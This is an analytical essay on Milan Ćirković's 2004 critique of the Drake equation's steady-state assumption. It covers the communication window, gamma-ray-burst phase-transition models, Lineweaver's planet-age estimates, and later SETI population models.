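# Ćirković's temporal critique of the Drake equation

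## The Drake equation and the idea of a changing galaxy before 2004

The Drake equation estimates N, the number of civilizations in the galaxy with which communication is possible, by multiplying a series of factors. The American astronomer Frank Drake wrote it in 1961 for the first meeting on SETI, the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, which mostly consists of listening for signals with radio telescopes. Drake meant it as an agenda, with each factor standing for something the participants would need to know before they could judge how hard it would be to find another civilization. People have since used the equation to argue that the galaxy holds many civilizations or hardly any.

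In *The Temporal Aspect of the Drake Equation and SETI* (2004), the Belgrade astronomer Milan Ćirković argued that the equation misleads the search for extraterrestrial intelligence because it treats the galaxy's history as uniform. Parts of that argument were already old, since work on the timing of civilizations goes back at least to 1971. By 2001, two astronomers had also published models of how conditions for life might have changed, one based on gamma-ray bursts and the other on chemistry.

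### The equation and its symbols

No single form of the equation is canonical. Ćirković uses a version found in Iosif Shklovskii and Carl Sagan's 1966 book *Intelligent Life in the Universe*:

N = R∗ · fg · fp · ne · fl · fi · fc · L

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| N | number of civilizations in the galaxy with which communication is possible |
| R∗ | mean rate of star formation in the galaxy, in stars per year |
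| fg | fraction of stars suitable for supporting life |
| fp | fraction of stars with planetary systems |
| ne | number of planets per system with conditions suitable for the origin and evolution of life |
| fl | fraction of suitable planets where life originates and evolves into more complex forms |
| fi | fraction of life-bearing planets with intelligence |
| fc | fraction of planets with intelligence that develop a technological phase capable of interstellar communication |
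| L | mean lifetime of a technological civilization, in years |

Authors broadly agree on what the middle factors mean but disagree widely about their values. The meaning of L is less settled. In *A joint analysis of the Drake equation and the Fermi paradox*, Prantzos (2013) argues that if N counts civilizations that communicate by radio, then L must be the length of their radio phase, not their total lifetime. Ćirković keeps L as the total lifetime and accounts for the difference with a separate correction, the communication window.

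### Why the equation describes a steady state

The product of all the factors except L is the birth rate b, the number of communicating civilizations that arise in the galaxy per year, so N = bL. Suppose, for illustration, that one civilization arises every 100 years and each lasts 10,000 years. The civilizations alive at any moment are the 100 that arose in the past 10,000 years. A century later, one more has appeared and one has died out, so there are still 100. The same rule gives the number of students at a university from the yearly intake and the length of the course. Both calculations go wrong if the rate changes, for example if last year's intake was twice the usual size.

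Glade, Ballet and Bastien (2011), in *A Stochastic Process Approach of the Drake Equation Parameters*, derived the rule formally. They assume that the galaxy starts empty and that civilizations arise at random, independently of one another, at a constant average rate b. The expected number alive at time t is then b multiplied by the integral, from 0 to t, of r(u), the probability that a civilization survives to age u. The integral grows with t and levels off at L once t exceeds the longest lifetime of any civilization, so the expected number levels off at bL, the value the Drake equation gives. Kipping (2021), in *A Stationary Drake Equation Distribution as a Balance of Birth-Death Processes*, reached the same mean by assuming that every civilization has a constant risk of collapse. In both treatments N follows a Poisson distribution with mean bL, the usual pattern for counts of independent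 random events. If the mean is 100, N typically differs from it by about 10 (calculated here), so chance alone causes little error in the equation.

The derivation requires the birth rate to be stationary (constant) only over a period about as long as the longest-lived civilizations last. A galaxy could change a great deal over 10 billion years and still satisfy N = bL today, provided that b is the present birth rate.

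Finding the present birth rate is difficult because stars whose planets carry civilizations now must have formed long ago. In our case the delay was about 4.5 billion years, and Prantzos notes that time does not appear in the equation's terms to allow for it. The version in *Artificial Broadcasts as Galactic Populations* (2024) includes the delay by making the rate at which new societies appear proportional to star formation at that earlier date. *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation* (2026) recommends the looser, common practice of treating the parameters as averages, which may cover different conditions in space and time. An average over the galaxy's whole history will generally differ from the present value if conditions have changed.

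One popular variant has the averaging built in. It replaces the product R∗L with

R∗L = n∗L/t₀

where n∗ is the number of stars in the galaxy now and t₀ is the galaxy's age, about 12 billion years in Ćirković's paper. The attraction is practical, since astronomers can in principle measure n∗ and t₀, and the ratio L/t₀ sets the lifetime of a civilization directly against the lifetime of the galaxy. But n∗/t₀ is the rate at which stars would have formed if they had formed steadily. Schleicher and Bovino (2022), in *The Fermi paradox*, give figures that show the gap: about 100 billion stars in 10 billion years makes an average of 10 a year, while the present rate is nearer 4.

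Ćirković calls this a "catch" but plays it down. The early bursts of star formation happened when metallicity (the share of elements heavier than helium, which rocky planets need) was low, so the surplus of early stars probably produced few planets of interest. That seems right, but it replaces one departure from uniformity, in the star formation rate, with another, in metallicity.

The same assumption can be implicit in an estimate. The 1972 paper *Astronomical Aspects of Interstellar Communication* assumes 2 billion habitable planets, each with a single technological period of 100,000 years, and estimates 40,000 civilizations, about 500 light-years apart. These figures are consistent only if the technological periods are equally likely to fall anywhere in a span of about 5 billion years (calculated here).

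### Fermi's question and Hart's argument

An estimate of 40,000 was low for the time. The participants in the 1961 meeting had concluded that N was roughly equal to L, which implies about one new civilization a year, and that the galaxy probably held between 1,000 and 100 million civilizations. Ćirković puts the conventional estimates of the 1960s and 1970s at a million to a billion. For example, *Xenology*, a book-length survey of the subject from 1979, gives a figure of 100 million communicating civilizations. The standfirst of *The Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence*, published in Scientific American in 1975, said there could be "little doubt" that civilizations more advanced than ours exist.

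If the galaxy holds many civilizations, it is odd that none has turned up. Around 1950, the physicist Enrico Fermi asked over lunch where everybody was. The astrophysicist James Annis reconstructs the reasoning in *An Astrophysical Explanation for the Great Silence*. The galaxy is roughly 100,000 light-years across. A civilization spreading from star to star at a thousandth of the speed of light, which is slow enough to include long pauses for settling each new system, would cross it in about 100 million years. More careful studies put this colonization time between 50 million and a billion years. Since the galaxy is about 10 billion years old, a civilization with even a modest head start should have been everywhere long ago. The tension between the galaxy's age and size and the absence of any sign of other civilizations is now known as the Fermi paradox, or the Great Silence.

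As Universe Today's *Beyond "Fermi's Paradox" II* points out, Fermi only raised a question, and it was the astronomer Michael Hart who argued that nobody else exists. In *An Explanation for the Absence of Extraterrestrials on Earth*, Hart (1975) starts from the observation, which he calls Fact A, that there are no intelligent beings from outer space on Earth now. He sorts the possible explanations into four groups: space travel is infeasible, the others chose not to come, they have not had time to get here, or they came and left. He rejects all four and concludes that we are probably the first civilization in the galaxy. In 1980 the physicist Frank Tipler strengthened the case with self-reproducing probes, which would visit every star and build copies of themselves on the way, so nobody would need to travel in person.

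Hart's treatment of the third group matters most here because it concerns timing. Ships that travel at a tenth of the speed of light and never pause would cross most of the galaxy in 650,000 years. Pauses about as long as the voyages would double that, and Hart allows 2 million years to be safe. If 2 million years is one unit, the galaxy is 5,000 units old. If the others have not had time to reach us, then the first spacefaring species took some 5,000 units to appear and the second, ours, followed less than one unit later. Hart calls this "a quite remarkable coincidence" and dismisses the explanation.

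Two civilizations arising within 2 million years of each other would be a remarkable coincidence only if civilizations were equally likely to arise at any time over 10 billion years. If something had prevented them all from arising until recently, they would appear close together in time. Hart did not consider that possibility. His argument against the optimists therefore relies on their own assumption that the galaxy's history was uniform.

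### Earlier work on time

By then a few people had begun to take time into account. J. Kreifeldt published "A formulation for the number of communicative civilizations in the galaxy" in the journal *Icarus* in 1971, and S. G. Wallenhorst published "The Drake Equation Reexamined" in 1981. Tsumura (2026), in *Spacetime Contactability in Galactic Civilization Networks*, places both at the start of a line of studies, including Ćirković's, that added lifetimes, rates of appearance and time-dependent histories to descriptions of the galactic population.

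Tsumura also describes an early contribution by J. Freeman and M. Lampton, from 1975, that concerns extinct civilizations. If civilizations have been appearing for much longer than any of them lasts, those that have ever existed far outnumber those alive now. In the invented example above, with one birth per century for 10 billion years, 100 million civilizations would have existed and 100 would still be broadcasting (calculated here). Glade and colleagues report that Drake mentioned the missing time dependence in a 1991 book with Dava Sobel, but did not pursue the biases that follow from it.

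Explaining why the galaxy would have changed requires a physical cause, not just a formula that includes time. Ćirković credits J. N. Clarke, in a 1981 *Icarus* paper, as the first of a small group of authors to propose one. Their models include what Ćirković calls a global regulation mechanism, a process that destroys or holds back complex life across much of the galaxy at once, and did so especially early in the galaxy's history. Annis published the fullest pre-2004 version in 1999.

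### Annis and the gamma-ray bursts

Gamma-ray bursts are flashes of high-energy radiation from explosions in distant galaxies, typically lasting about ten seconds. Astronomers were recording about 300 a year across the whole sky. With roughly a billion galaxies in the observable universe, that is about one burst per galaxy every 3 million years.

Annis then argues that the rate of bursts must have fallen. The leading candidate for their cause was the collision of neutron stars, whose numbers follow the history of star formation, and star formation had been declining for 10 billion years. He assumes that the rate falls exponentially, by a factor of about 2.7 every 2.5 billion years. He then sets the curve so that its average over 15 billion years, his figure for the time elapsed, matches the observed average. This gives a present interval between bursts of about 220 million years.

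The argument depends on the assumption that each burst causes a mass extinction on land throughout the galaxy. For a few seconds, a burst at the galactic centre would deliver to Earth about a tenth of the energy flux of sunlight. The atmosphere would stop the gamma rays, but the burst would do its harm by damaging the ozone layer. Losing half of the ozone would raise the most harmful ultraviolet light at the surface by a factor of 50. Annis acknowledges that lethality is an assumption. It looks weaker now, because bursts emit their energy in narrow beams and, as Schleicher and Bovino observe, each would strike only part of the galaxy.

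The last estimate Annis needs is how long intelligence takes to evolve. Since the bursts are supposed to kill land animals but not all life, evolution resumes from the colonization of land rather than from the first cell. Annis allows about 100 million years for sufficiently complex land animals to evolve, citing as evidence that birds and mammals have about ten times the brain mass of fish and reptiles of equal body mass. He allows another 100 million years for intelligence to arise among them. The total of 200 million years is close to the present interval between bursts.

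In Annis's model, no planet had time to produce a civilization while gamma-ray bursts came every few million years. The gaps between bursts are now long enough for the first time. Annis calls this change a phase transition, by analogy with water freezing, because a suppressing force falls below a threshold and something previously impossible begins to happen everywhere at about the same time. The model implies that civilizations are now appearing across the galaxy and will fill it within another 100 million years. The time available to any of them is the time since the last burst, not the 10 billion years in Fermi's question.

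This supplies the common cause that was missing from the explanation Hart rejected. The match between the two timescales is fragile, though. If the time constant is 5 billion years and everything else is unchanged, the present interval between bursts falls to about 21 million years, and it would not reach 200 million years for another 11 billion years (calculated here). The evolutionary figure also comes from a single planet. The model also works better if colonization is slow. If it takes closer to Hart's 2 million years, a species that started 10 million years before us, well within the present quiet interval, has had ample time to arrive.

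### Lineweaver and the age of other Earths

The Big Bang produced almost nothing heavier than helium. Stars made the heavier elements, which built up over billions of years, and a planet like Earth could not form until there was enough of them. In his 2001 paper *An Estimate of the Age Distribution of Terrestrial Planets in the Universe*, Charles Lineweaver estimated when that happened, and so how old the typical Earth-like planet is.

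A star with too few metals (astronomers' word for all elements heavier than helium) lacks the material to form Earth-like planets, but too many metals also seem to be harmful. The giant planets found orbiting very close to their stars tended to be around metal-rich stars, and Lineweaver assumes that such a giant destroys any Earth-like planet in its way as it migrates inward. Comparing 32 host stars with ordinary Sun-like stars nearby, he estimates the chance of a destructive giant at about 5 per cent for a star with the Sun's metallicity and above 95 per cent for stars with more than two and a half times that metallicity. He assumes that the chance of forming an Earth-like planet rises linearly with metallicity, from zero at a tenth of the Sun's value. He then multiplies this chance by the chance that the planet is not destroyed to get the probability that a star of a given metallicity has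 one.

Lineweaver combines that probability with the star formation rate of the universe and the build-up of metals over time. Earth-like planets begin to form about 1.5 billion years after the first stars. Their average age today is 6.4 billion years, 1.8 ± 0.9 billion years more than Earth's, and about three quarters of them are older than Earth. The error bar covers the uncertainty in star formation and a range of starting points for the straight line, but not the possibility that the relation isn't linear. *Terrestrial planets across space and time* (2016) gives a compatible mean age of 7 ± 1 billion years for such planets around Sun-like stars. Ćirković cites the 1.8 billion years as a result about our galaxy's habitable zone, but Lineweaver calculated it for the universe as a whole, so it applies to the Milky Way only if our galaxy has had a fairly typical history.

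Lineweaver's result shows that the galaxy has changed over time, but the change came early and does not explain why no extraterrestrials are here. If life keeps pace with its planet, the average inhabited world is 1.8 billion years ahead of us, or 18 times the 100 million years needed for colonization (calculated here). To get from planets to life, however, Lineweaver has to assume that metallicity matters more than other influences that vary with time, among which he lists gamma-ray bursts. Annis assumes that the bursts matter more. In his model, the extra 1.8 billion years give the older planets no advantage, because bursts repeatedly returned their land life to its starting point.

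## Ćirković's 2004 argument and its worked example

Ćirković accepts the Drake equation's algebra but criticizes its use as a guide to which SETI searches astronomers should run, for how long and at what cost. The equation featured prominently in research proposals. One practical question he has in mind is how long a search would have to continue before anyone could expect it to find something.

Ćirković thinks the most telling sign of the equation's inadequacy is that almost four decades of searching had found nothing, despite predictions of up to a billion civilizations. This is weak evidence against the equation, because such a prediction can fail if the values entered into the equation were wrong or if telescopes had covered too little of the sky. The case against the equation has to rest on its structure, where Ćirković finds two faults. They push N in opposite directions and, he says,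 may partly cancel.

Ćirković's paper exists in two versions. In the abstract of the June 2003 preprint, he wrote that the equation relies on "unverifiable and possibly false assumptions". In the abstract published a year later, he called them only "unverified", a milder criticism because someone might still verify them. He also added a passage about Frank Tipler, discussed below, to the published text. The figures in this section follow the preprint.

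### The communication window

The first fault is that N grows without limit as L does, since N = bL. Ćirković calls this senseless for the finite region of space and time that SETI can search. But he doesn't think a very large L is absurd in itself, because some physicists have argued that a civilization could survive indefinitely in an ever-expanding universe. The optimists of the 1960s and 1970s took advantage of the lack of a limit on L, since a large enough L can offset a tiny value of any other factor in the equation.

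The infinity is easy to remove because no civilization can be older than the galaxy, so N can never exceed the number of civilizations ever born. Glade and colleagues' formula includes this limit, since the expected number after a time t is at most b multiplied by t. Haqq-Misra and Kopparapu (2017), in *The Drake Equation as a Function of Spectral Type and Time*, set a tighter limit by assuming that a civilization cannot outlast its star's stable phase. A star like the Sun is stable for about 10 billion years, so if evolution takes 4 billion, a civilization could last at most about 6 billion. These limits still allow L to be billions of years, so they do not settle whether N is large.

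Ćirković's better reason for distrusting a large L is about detection. He cites Lineweaver's result that Earth-like planets are on average 1.8 billion years older than ours, and adds that some must be perhaps 3 billion years older. He expects the oldest societies to dominate the population. A billion years ago, Earth was still far from having even the simplest animals, and he finds it "preposterous" to imagine communicating across a gap of that size.

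A civilization is therefore a target for SETI only during what he calls its communication window. The window opens when the civilization develops the necessary technology and closes when it dies out or moves on to methods that we cannot detect. If ξ is the window's share of the civilization's lifetime, the equation should contain ξL in place of L. For example, if civilizations last a million years but we could detect them for only the first 10,000, then ξ is 0.01 and N falls by a factor of 100 (calculated here). Ćirković says that ξ is below 1 by definition, and perhaps far below 1 given how fast human communications have changed, but he does not estimate it.

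### Whether L already meant this

An obvious objection, already implied by Prantzos's definition of L, is that the correction is unnecessary because L never meant the total lifetime. Strobel's *National Radio Astronomy Observatory Green Bank* transcribes the plaque at the site of the 1961 meeting, which defines L as the "average longevity of the communicative phase". The SETI Institute's *The Drake Equation* defines it as the average time for which civilizations produce detectable signs. In *Reflections on the Equation* (2013), Drake wrote of longevity "in a detectable state" and held that the existing seven factors could absorb every addition anyone had suggested to him.

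Ćirković would reply that he was criticizing the version he quoted, where L is the mean lifetime of a technological civilization. That loose definition was in circulation, so his criticism applies to it, but not to the equation Drake wrote. Ćirković has since largely conceded the point. In *Longevity is the key factor in the search for technosignatures*, Balbi and Ćirković (2021) acknowledge that authors have usually defined L as the duration of the communication phase, but object that this definition doesn't specify what kind of communication counts.

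Drake and Ćirković disagree about facts as well as words, as a demonstration from Drake's lectures shows. Drake would ask the audience to guess L. Suppose that out of 100 people, 90 say 100 years, 9 say 2,000 years and one says a billion years. The mean is about 10 million years, and nearly all of it comes from the single highest guess. Drake concluded that a few very long-lived civilizations probably dominate the population, so any civilization we detect is likely to be far more advanced than we are. Ćirković agrees that they dominate but concludes that we can't detect them. If no civilization is detectable for more than 10,000 years, the billion-year guess drops to 10,000 and the mean to 370 years (calculated here).

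The size of the first effect depends on whether very old civilizations still produce anything we can detect. Drake noted that our own civilization is getting quieter as cable television and mobile phones replace powerful transmitters, but that an advanced society might broadcast deliberately, out of altruism towards newcomers. Ćirković offers little argument beyond the size of the gap between such civilizations and ours, which makes a conversation between equals hard to imagine but doesn't show that an old civilization would be undetectable.

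His later work weakens the claim further. In *Persistence of Technosignatures*, Ćirković, Vukotić and Stojanović (2019) reuse the symbol ξ for the duration of a technosignature (any detectable sign of technology) divided by the lifetime of the civilization that made it. This ratio has no upper limit. It is already 1.65 for the Great Pyramid, which has outlasted ancient Egypt. For a Dyson sphere, a hypothetical structure built around a star to collect its energy, they suggest 1,000 or more. The ratio should stay below 1 for radio beacons, which somebody has to power and maintain. The 2004 correction is therefore right for signals but could raise N in a search for artifacts.

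Balbi and Ćirković then simulated a million technosignatures within 1,000 light-years of Earth, with durations spread evenly across the orders of magnitude up to a billion years. The vast majority of those detectable today were long-lasting, whether the signatures appeared at a constant rate or followed the ages of suitable planets. Drake's lecture audience had reached a similar result using slips of paper.

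### The steady-state analogy

The paper's title refers to the second fault, the assumption of a uniform history, which Ćirković considers the more important. He calls this assumption uniformitarianism and compares it with the steady-state theory, which Hermann Bondi, Thomas Gold and Fred Hoyle proposed in 1948. In that theory, the universe looks much the same at all times. It was in many ways tidier than the Big Bang theory but lost to it, and the Big Bang's supporters were willing to propose epochs that nobody had observed. Ćirković thinks astrobiology is now where cosmology was half a century earlier.

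The comparison shows that a uniform history can be attractive but wrong. It is not evidence that the galaxy's capacity for life changed, let alone that it did so recently. To support those claims, Ćirković turns to Lineweaver's work on metallicity, which divides the galaxy's history into at least two periods, and to the phase transition models of Clarke and Annis, which add a further division.

Defenders of the equation have an answer that covers only some of its factors. Prantzos points out that star formation in the Milky Way has gone on at a fairly constant pace for billions of years, so the steady state is a good approximation here. It would fail in an elliptical galaxy, which formed nearly all its stars in the first couple of billion years. Kipping argues that the galaxy has so many stars, of so many types and ages, that the average rate of emergence does not change. Averaging over 100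 billion stars smooths out differences between them, but not a change that affects them all at once, which is what a global regulation mechanism would produce.

### The worked example

To show how much the assumption could matter, Ćirković imagines a galaxy in which fl, the fraction of suitable planets that develop complex life, changes suddenly. This fraction is one in a million for the first 11 billion years. Then lethal events become rare enough for complex life to survive, and fl jumps to 0.9, where it stays for the billion years up to the present. Stars form at 5 a year, ne is 1, and the four other fractions are each 0.1.

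Someone who assumed a uniform history would use the average fl, which Ćirković gives as 0.072, and get N = 3.6 × 10⁻⁵ ξL. Using the present value of 0.9 gives N = 4.5 × 10⁻⁴ ξL. If the communication window lasts 10,000 years, the first formula gives 0.36 civilizations, so we should expect to be alone, while the second gives 4.5, so there would be others to look for. Ćirković says that for windows of about 100,000 years or less, this difference may determine whether searching for other civilizations makes sense at all.

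The figure of 0.072 in the average is slightly wrong. It should be 0.9 divided by 12, or 0.075; rounding a twelfth to 0.08 first gives 0.072. The corrected average formula is 3.75 × 10⁻⁵ ξL, and the two results then differ by a factor of exactly 12, apart from a negligible contribution from the early period (calculated here).

The factor arises because both calculations imply the same total, about 450,000 civilizations over the life of the galaxy, but one spreads them over 12 billion years and the other over only the last billion. In general the ratio is t₀/(t₀ − tp), where t₀ is the galaxy's age and tp the date of the change, so it is larger the later the change came. A change 4 billion years after the galaxy formed would make a difference of only 1.5, while one that came 200 million years ago would make a difference of 60 (calculated here).

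In this example, the conventional estimate, which averages fl and takes L as the full lifetime, is 3.75 × 10⁻⁵ L. The corrected figure is 4.5 × 10⁻⁴ ξL, where ξ is the window's share of the lifetime. The two faults cancel when ξ is about 0.08. If ξ is smaller, the conventional estimate is too high despite the sudden improvement in conditions.

It is hard to say who has made the mistake in Ćirković's example. Nobody has measured fl over the galaxy's history, so there is no average to misuse. The optimists judged mostly from Earth, where life did arise, and chose values of fl close to 1, which would have been right in Ćirković's invented galaxy. The criticism applies better to the star formation rate, which people do estimate by dividing the number of stars by the galaxy's age.

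The direction of the error is also an assumption. Averaging underestimates N only if conditions are better now than in the past. Our existence shows that fl is not zero today, but not that it is high or has risen. If birth rates peaked in the past, averaging would overestimate N.

Ćirković expected real factors to change in a more complicated way than the step he used, but he thought anyone who wanted to keep the idea of a phase transition had to accept some such jump. In 1980, Tipler had acknowledged that his case against extraterrestrials assumed that the probabilities in the equation do not vary rapidly with the galaxy's age. In a passage he added to the published paper, which the website Centauri Dreams quotes, Ćirković responds that a phase transition is exactly such a variation.

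### A general equation

The preprint contains a correction factor and a step function, but no equation for a galaxy whose conditions change in some other way. One can be written in a line (derived here):

N(t₀) = ∫ b(t) S(t₀ − t) dt, with t running from 0 to t₀

Here t is the time since the galaxy formed, t₀ is the present and b(t) is the birth rate at time t. S(a) is the chance that a civilization born a years ago is still in its communication window. The integral adds up the civilizations born at each date in the galaxy's history that we could still detect.

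Now suppose that windows are short compared with the time over which the birth rate changes. S then falls to zero before b(t) has had time to differ much from its present value, so b(t₀) can come out of the integral. What remains is the sum of S over all ages, which is the average length of the window, ξL. The result is

N(t₀) ≈ b(t₀) · ξL

which is the Drake equation with present values. The approximation is very good. If the birth rate doubled every billion years and every window lasted a million years, it would be too high by less than 0.04 per cent (calculated here). *Undetected past contacts with technological species* (2026) relies on the same condition to treat the rate at which signals appear as constant. The fault in the conventional method therefore lies in averaging over history. Multiplying the factors together is harmless.

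The same does not hold for long windows. The table applies three methods to Ćirković's invented galaxy, assuming every civilization has a window of the same length (all figures calculated for this report).

| Length of window | History-averaged fl | Present fl | Full integral |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 years | 0.375 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 100,000 years | 3.75 | 45 | 45 |
| 1 billion years | 37,500 | 450,000 | 450,000 |
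| 12 billion years | 450,000 | 5.4 million | 450,000 |

N stops growing once the window exceeds a billion years, because almost no civilizations are older than that. Ćirković likewise says that a civilization age of 10 billion years would be irrelevant in his model. The historical average becomes correct when windows last as long as the galaxy has existed. The whole history of b therefore matters for Dyson spheres that survive for billions of years, but only the recent past matters for radio signals.

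Glade and colleagues give a related formula that starts counting from the last galaxy-wide catastrophe and assumes a constant birth rate after it. Panov (2018), in *Dynamical generalizations of the Drake equation*, instead calculates the birth rate from the history of star formation, the time a civilization takes to develop and the lifetimes of stars of different masses. If star formation peaked about 5 billion years after the galactic disc began to form, and civilizations take about 5 billion years to develop, their number peaks around the present. Panov calls this a demographic wave, and it results from the delay in development without requiring any catastrophes.

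### Planets older than the change

That delay matters because Ćirković's example never specifies what happens to a planet at time t. The value fl(t) may apply to planets that form at t. Earth formed 4.5 billion years ago, when the invented galaxy was 7.5 billion years old, so it would have had a one-in-a-million chance of complex life. The planets with good prospects would all be under a billion years old, less than a quarter of the time Earth needed to produce a civilization. On this reading, the high value of fl would hardly have affected the present number of civilizations.

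Alternatively, fl(t) could apply to biospheres that reach the critical stage at t, regardless of when their planets formed. This reading fits Earth and is closer to what Annis had in mind. But Ćirković's figure then follows only if each planet reaches that stage once, at a fixed age, and cannot reach it again if the first time was too early.

But Ćirković appeals to Annis's model, in which land life starts again after each burst. Vukotić and Ćirković (2007), in *On the Timescale Forcing in Astrobiology*, used the same idea in a simulation where a burst can reset the "astrobiological clock" of an existing planet. Once bursts became rare, the galaxy would have had many old planets whose clocks could run to completion. Schleicher and Bovino argue more generally that an equation tied to the star formation rate leaves out such planets. Even a galaxy that had stopped forming stars could have civilizations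 on planets that formed billions of years ago.

The size of the omission can be estimated from Ćirković's numbers. Suitable planets form at a rate of 5 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 1, or one every 20 years, so about 550 million would have formed before the change. With fl at 0.9 and the last two fractions at 0.1 each, these planets would eventually produce about 5 million civilizations. If the civilizations matured evenly over the following billion years, they would appear at a rate of about 0.005 a year, 11 times the present birth rate in the example. With a detection window of 10,000 years, about 50 civilizations from the older planets alone would be detectable at any time, compared with 4.5 in total in the example (calculated here).

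That estimate is too high, since some of the old planets would have become uninhabitable in the meantime. It also depends strongly on how quickly the rest mature. If the same 5 million civilizations appeared over 5 billion years, the rate would be only about twice the example's. If they all matured within 100 million years of one another, the rate would be 110 times the example's, but only briefly (calculated here). Panov modelled a burst of this kind, with life starting across the galaxy 6 billion years after the disc began to form and civilizations following about 5 billion years later. Panov concluded that, with the disc now 12 billion years old, we could be living either before or after the peak.

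## Models and evidence since 2004: did the galaxy change recently?

Ćirković's hypothetical galaxy changes in a single step because he assumed that it would. A model of the cause would have to produce the change without taking its timing as an input. Ćirković and his Belgrade colleague Branislav Vukotić made a first attempt at such a model in 2007.

### A galaxy with resets

Vukotić and Ćirković ran a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws the uncertain quantities at random and records the outcome. Each planet gets an age from Lineweaver's distribution and a time it needs to evolve intelligence, which can be anything from 100 million to 10¹⁶ years. Gamma-ray bursts strike at random, at a rate that falls exponentially:

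ν(t) = ν₀ exp(−t/tγ)

Here ν₀ is the initial rate and tγ is the time the rate takes to fall by a factor of about 2.7. Schleicher and Bovino, citing the same observational study, use 5 billion years for tγ. At each burst, every planet has a probability Q of losing its progress and starting again with a new evolution time. Q combines the chance that the planet is within reach of the burst with the chance that the damage derails evolution. The simulation counts every planet that produces intelligence at least once, whatever happens to it afterwards.

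They made five runs with Q at 0.5 and five with Q at 0.99. The averaged results for Q at 0.99 show long plateaus, which they interpret as large groups of planets with correlated evolution times. One plateau includes the age of the Solar System. They conclude that planets like Earth may be rare in time but not in space, so there could be many others at about our stage.

The correlation follows almost directly from the assumption that one burst restarts 99 per cent of planets. The simulation shows the effects of a high Q but gives no reason to think Q is high.

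Q also determines how sudden the change is, because the burst rate falls slowly. Suppose land life needs 200 million years without a burst to produce a civilization, as Annis assumed. A planet's chance of getting that long rises from 1 to 50 per cent as the average interval between bursts grows from 43 million to 289 million years. This increase takes 4.7 billion years with Annis's rate of decline and 9.5 billion if tγ is 5 billion years (calculated here). The prospects of any one planet therefore improve gradually. A sudden change across the galaxy requires a Q close to 1, so that all the planets complete the 200 million years together, during the same long gap between bursts.

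### Carter's argument and the reply

Vukotić and Ćirković wanted correlated evolution times to answer an argument that the astrophysicist Brandon Carter published in 1983. Carter compared the time intelligence typically needs to evolve with the stable lifetime of a star. Nothing obvious connects the two timescales, so one is probably much longer than the other. Yet on Earth they agree to within a factor of two, since intelligence appeared about halfway through the Sun's life.

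If intelligence typically evolved in much less time than a star lasts, it should have appeared on Earth much earlier. Carter concluded that it typically takes far longer than a star's lifetime. On most planets, the star would then die before intelligence evolved, and only luck would produce it in time on the few others. Observers on those few planets will always find that intelligence took about as long to evolve as their star lasts, because they could not exist otherwise. On this argument, intelligence is extremely rare.

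In *Galactic Punctuated Equilibrium*, Ćirković, Vukotić and Dragićević (2009) reply that bursts could have delayed intelligence everywhere. Evolution might need only a few hundred million years and still finish late if something kept interrupting it, in which case our late arrival is not evidence that intelligence is improbable. They trace Carter's mistake to an assumption that the chance of intelligence rises steadily with time. They mock this assumption by applying it to a snail-like trait, since nobody would claim that the probability of a spiral shell with a particular pitch angle must keep rising. They also cite two earlier critics. Mario Livio argued that the two timescales may be connected, because a star's ultraviolet light affects how quickly a planet builds up the ozone that land life needs. P. A. Wilson objected that a single case, not chosen at random, says little about how long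 evolution usually takes.

Wilson's objection seems the strongest, since it needs no bursts. The reply based on bursts also introduces a coincidence, because nothing links the date when bursts became rare to the Sun's lifetime. Ćirković and colleagues acknowledge that this reply removes only one reason for thinking intelligence is rare. The 2007 simulation could even be consistent with Carter's conclusion. If its evolution times were spread evenly in years up to 10¹⁶, as the description implies, only about one in a million of them would be under 10 billion years. Spreading them evenly on a logarithmic scale would raise that to a quarter (calculated here).

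### The phase transition and its predictions

In *Astrobiological Phase Transition*, Ćirković (2006) generalized Annis's phase transition, and he and Vukotić published the full version in 2008. In this version, the galaxy had only pockets of simple life until the hazards declined, and we live during the brief transition that followed. Ćirković says this timing shouldn't surprise us, despite its low prior probability, because our own existence restricts when we could be looking (an observation selection effect).

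Gamma-ray bursts are the leading candidate for the global regulation mechanism, but the model could also work with other mechanisms. Vukotić and Ćirković mention comet showers and climate changes caused by crossing the galaxy's spiral arms, and point out that the risks add up.

The first of four predictions in Ćirković's abstract is that the risk of extinction has fallen over the history of life on Earth. The five largest known extinctions happened 445, 372, 252, 201 and 66 million years ago, at intervals of 73, 120, 51 and 135 million years (calculated here). Five events are too few to establish a trend, and a decline would support the model only if radiation from space had caused a good share of the extinctions. Some researchers have proposed that a gamma-ray burst caused the first of the five. *Multiverse Predictions for Habitability* (2025) notes that some link a supernova to at least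 one extinction, but calls the overall effect of supernovae uncertain.

The second and third predictions are that we will find no traces of galactic societies much older than ours and no signals from other galaxies. Both hold so far, but they would also hold if nobody else existed. Still, a single billion-year-old artifact would refute the model. The fourth prediction is that simple life is widespread. Nobody has confirmed any life beyond Earth, and finding some would equally support the "rare Earth" hypothesis, in which simple life is common and complex life is not.

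The 2008 version adds a more useful test. If bursts caused major extinctions on Earth, the Moon's surface should preserve evidence of intense radiation from about the same dates. There would be no reason to expect such a match if the galaxy were simply empty.

### How resets affect the error in N

Glade and colleagues also used their random process to estimate the error in N. The typical deviation, as a fraction of N, is 1/√(bL). With values they attribute to 1961, b is 0.001 civilizations a year, so a lifetime L of 10,000 years gives an N of 10 with an error of 31 per cent. (The 1961 meeting's own conclusion implied a much higher b, about one a year.) With more recent values, b is 0.07 and the same lifetime gives an N of 700 with an error of 4 per cent. The difference between 10 and 700 is far larger than either error, so chance matters much less than uncertainty about the factors.

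The method also allows b to change over time, as the general equation derived earlier does. In a galaxy with resets, the count starts again after each major catastrophe, and since nobody knows when the last one happened, the time elapsed since then is random too. Glade and colleagues leave the consequences to future work, but a simple case can be calculated here. Suppose catastrophes strike at a constant average rate and destroy every civilization, and civilizations otherwise survive until the next one. If the mean N is 100, its standard deviation is then about 100, compared with 10 for independent civilizations. If civilizations last much less time than the gaps between catastrophes, resets barely affect the standard deviation.

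### Stars in place of catastrophes

Haqq-Misra and Kopparapu doubt that the astronomical factors in the equation ever went through a phase transition. In 2004, Lineweaver and two colleagues calculated that rocky planets could not form until the galaxy was about 4 billion years old, because there were too few metals. But the star Kepler-444 is 11.2 billion years old and has five planets smaller than Earth. Haqq-Misra and Kopparapu therefore assume that essentially every star has had planets since the galaxy was a billion years old. This assumption goes beyond the evidence, because a single system shows only that early planets were possible, not that they were common. Even if rocky planets were delayed as Lineweaver calculated, the delay ended some 9 billion years ago.

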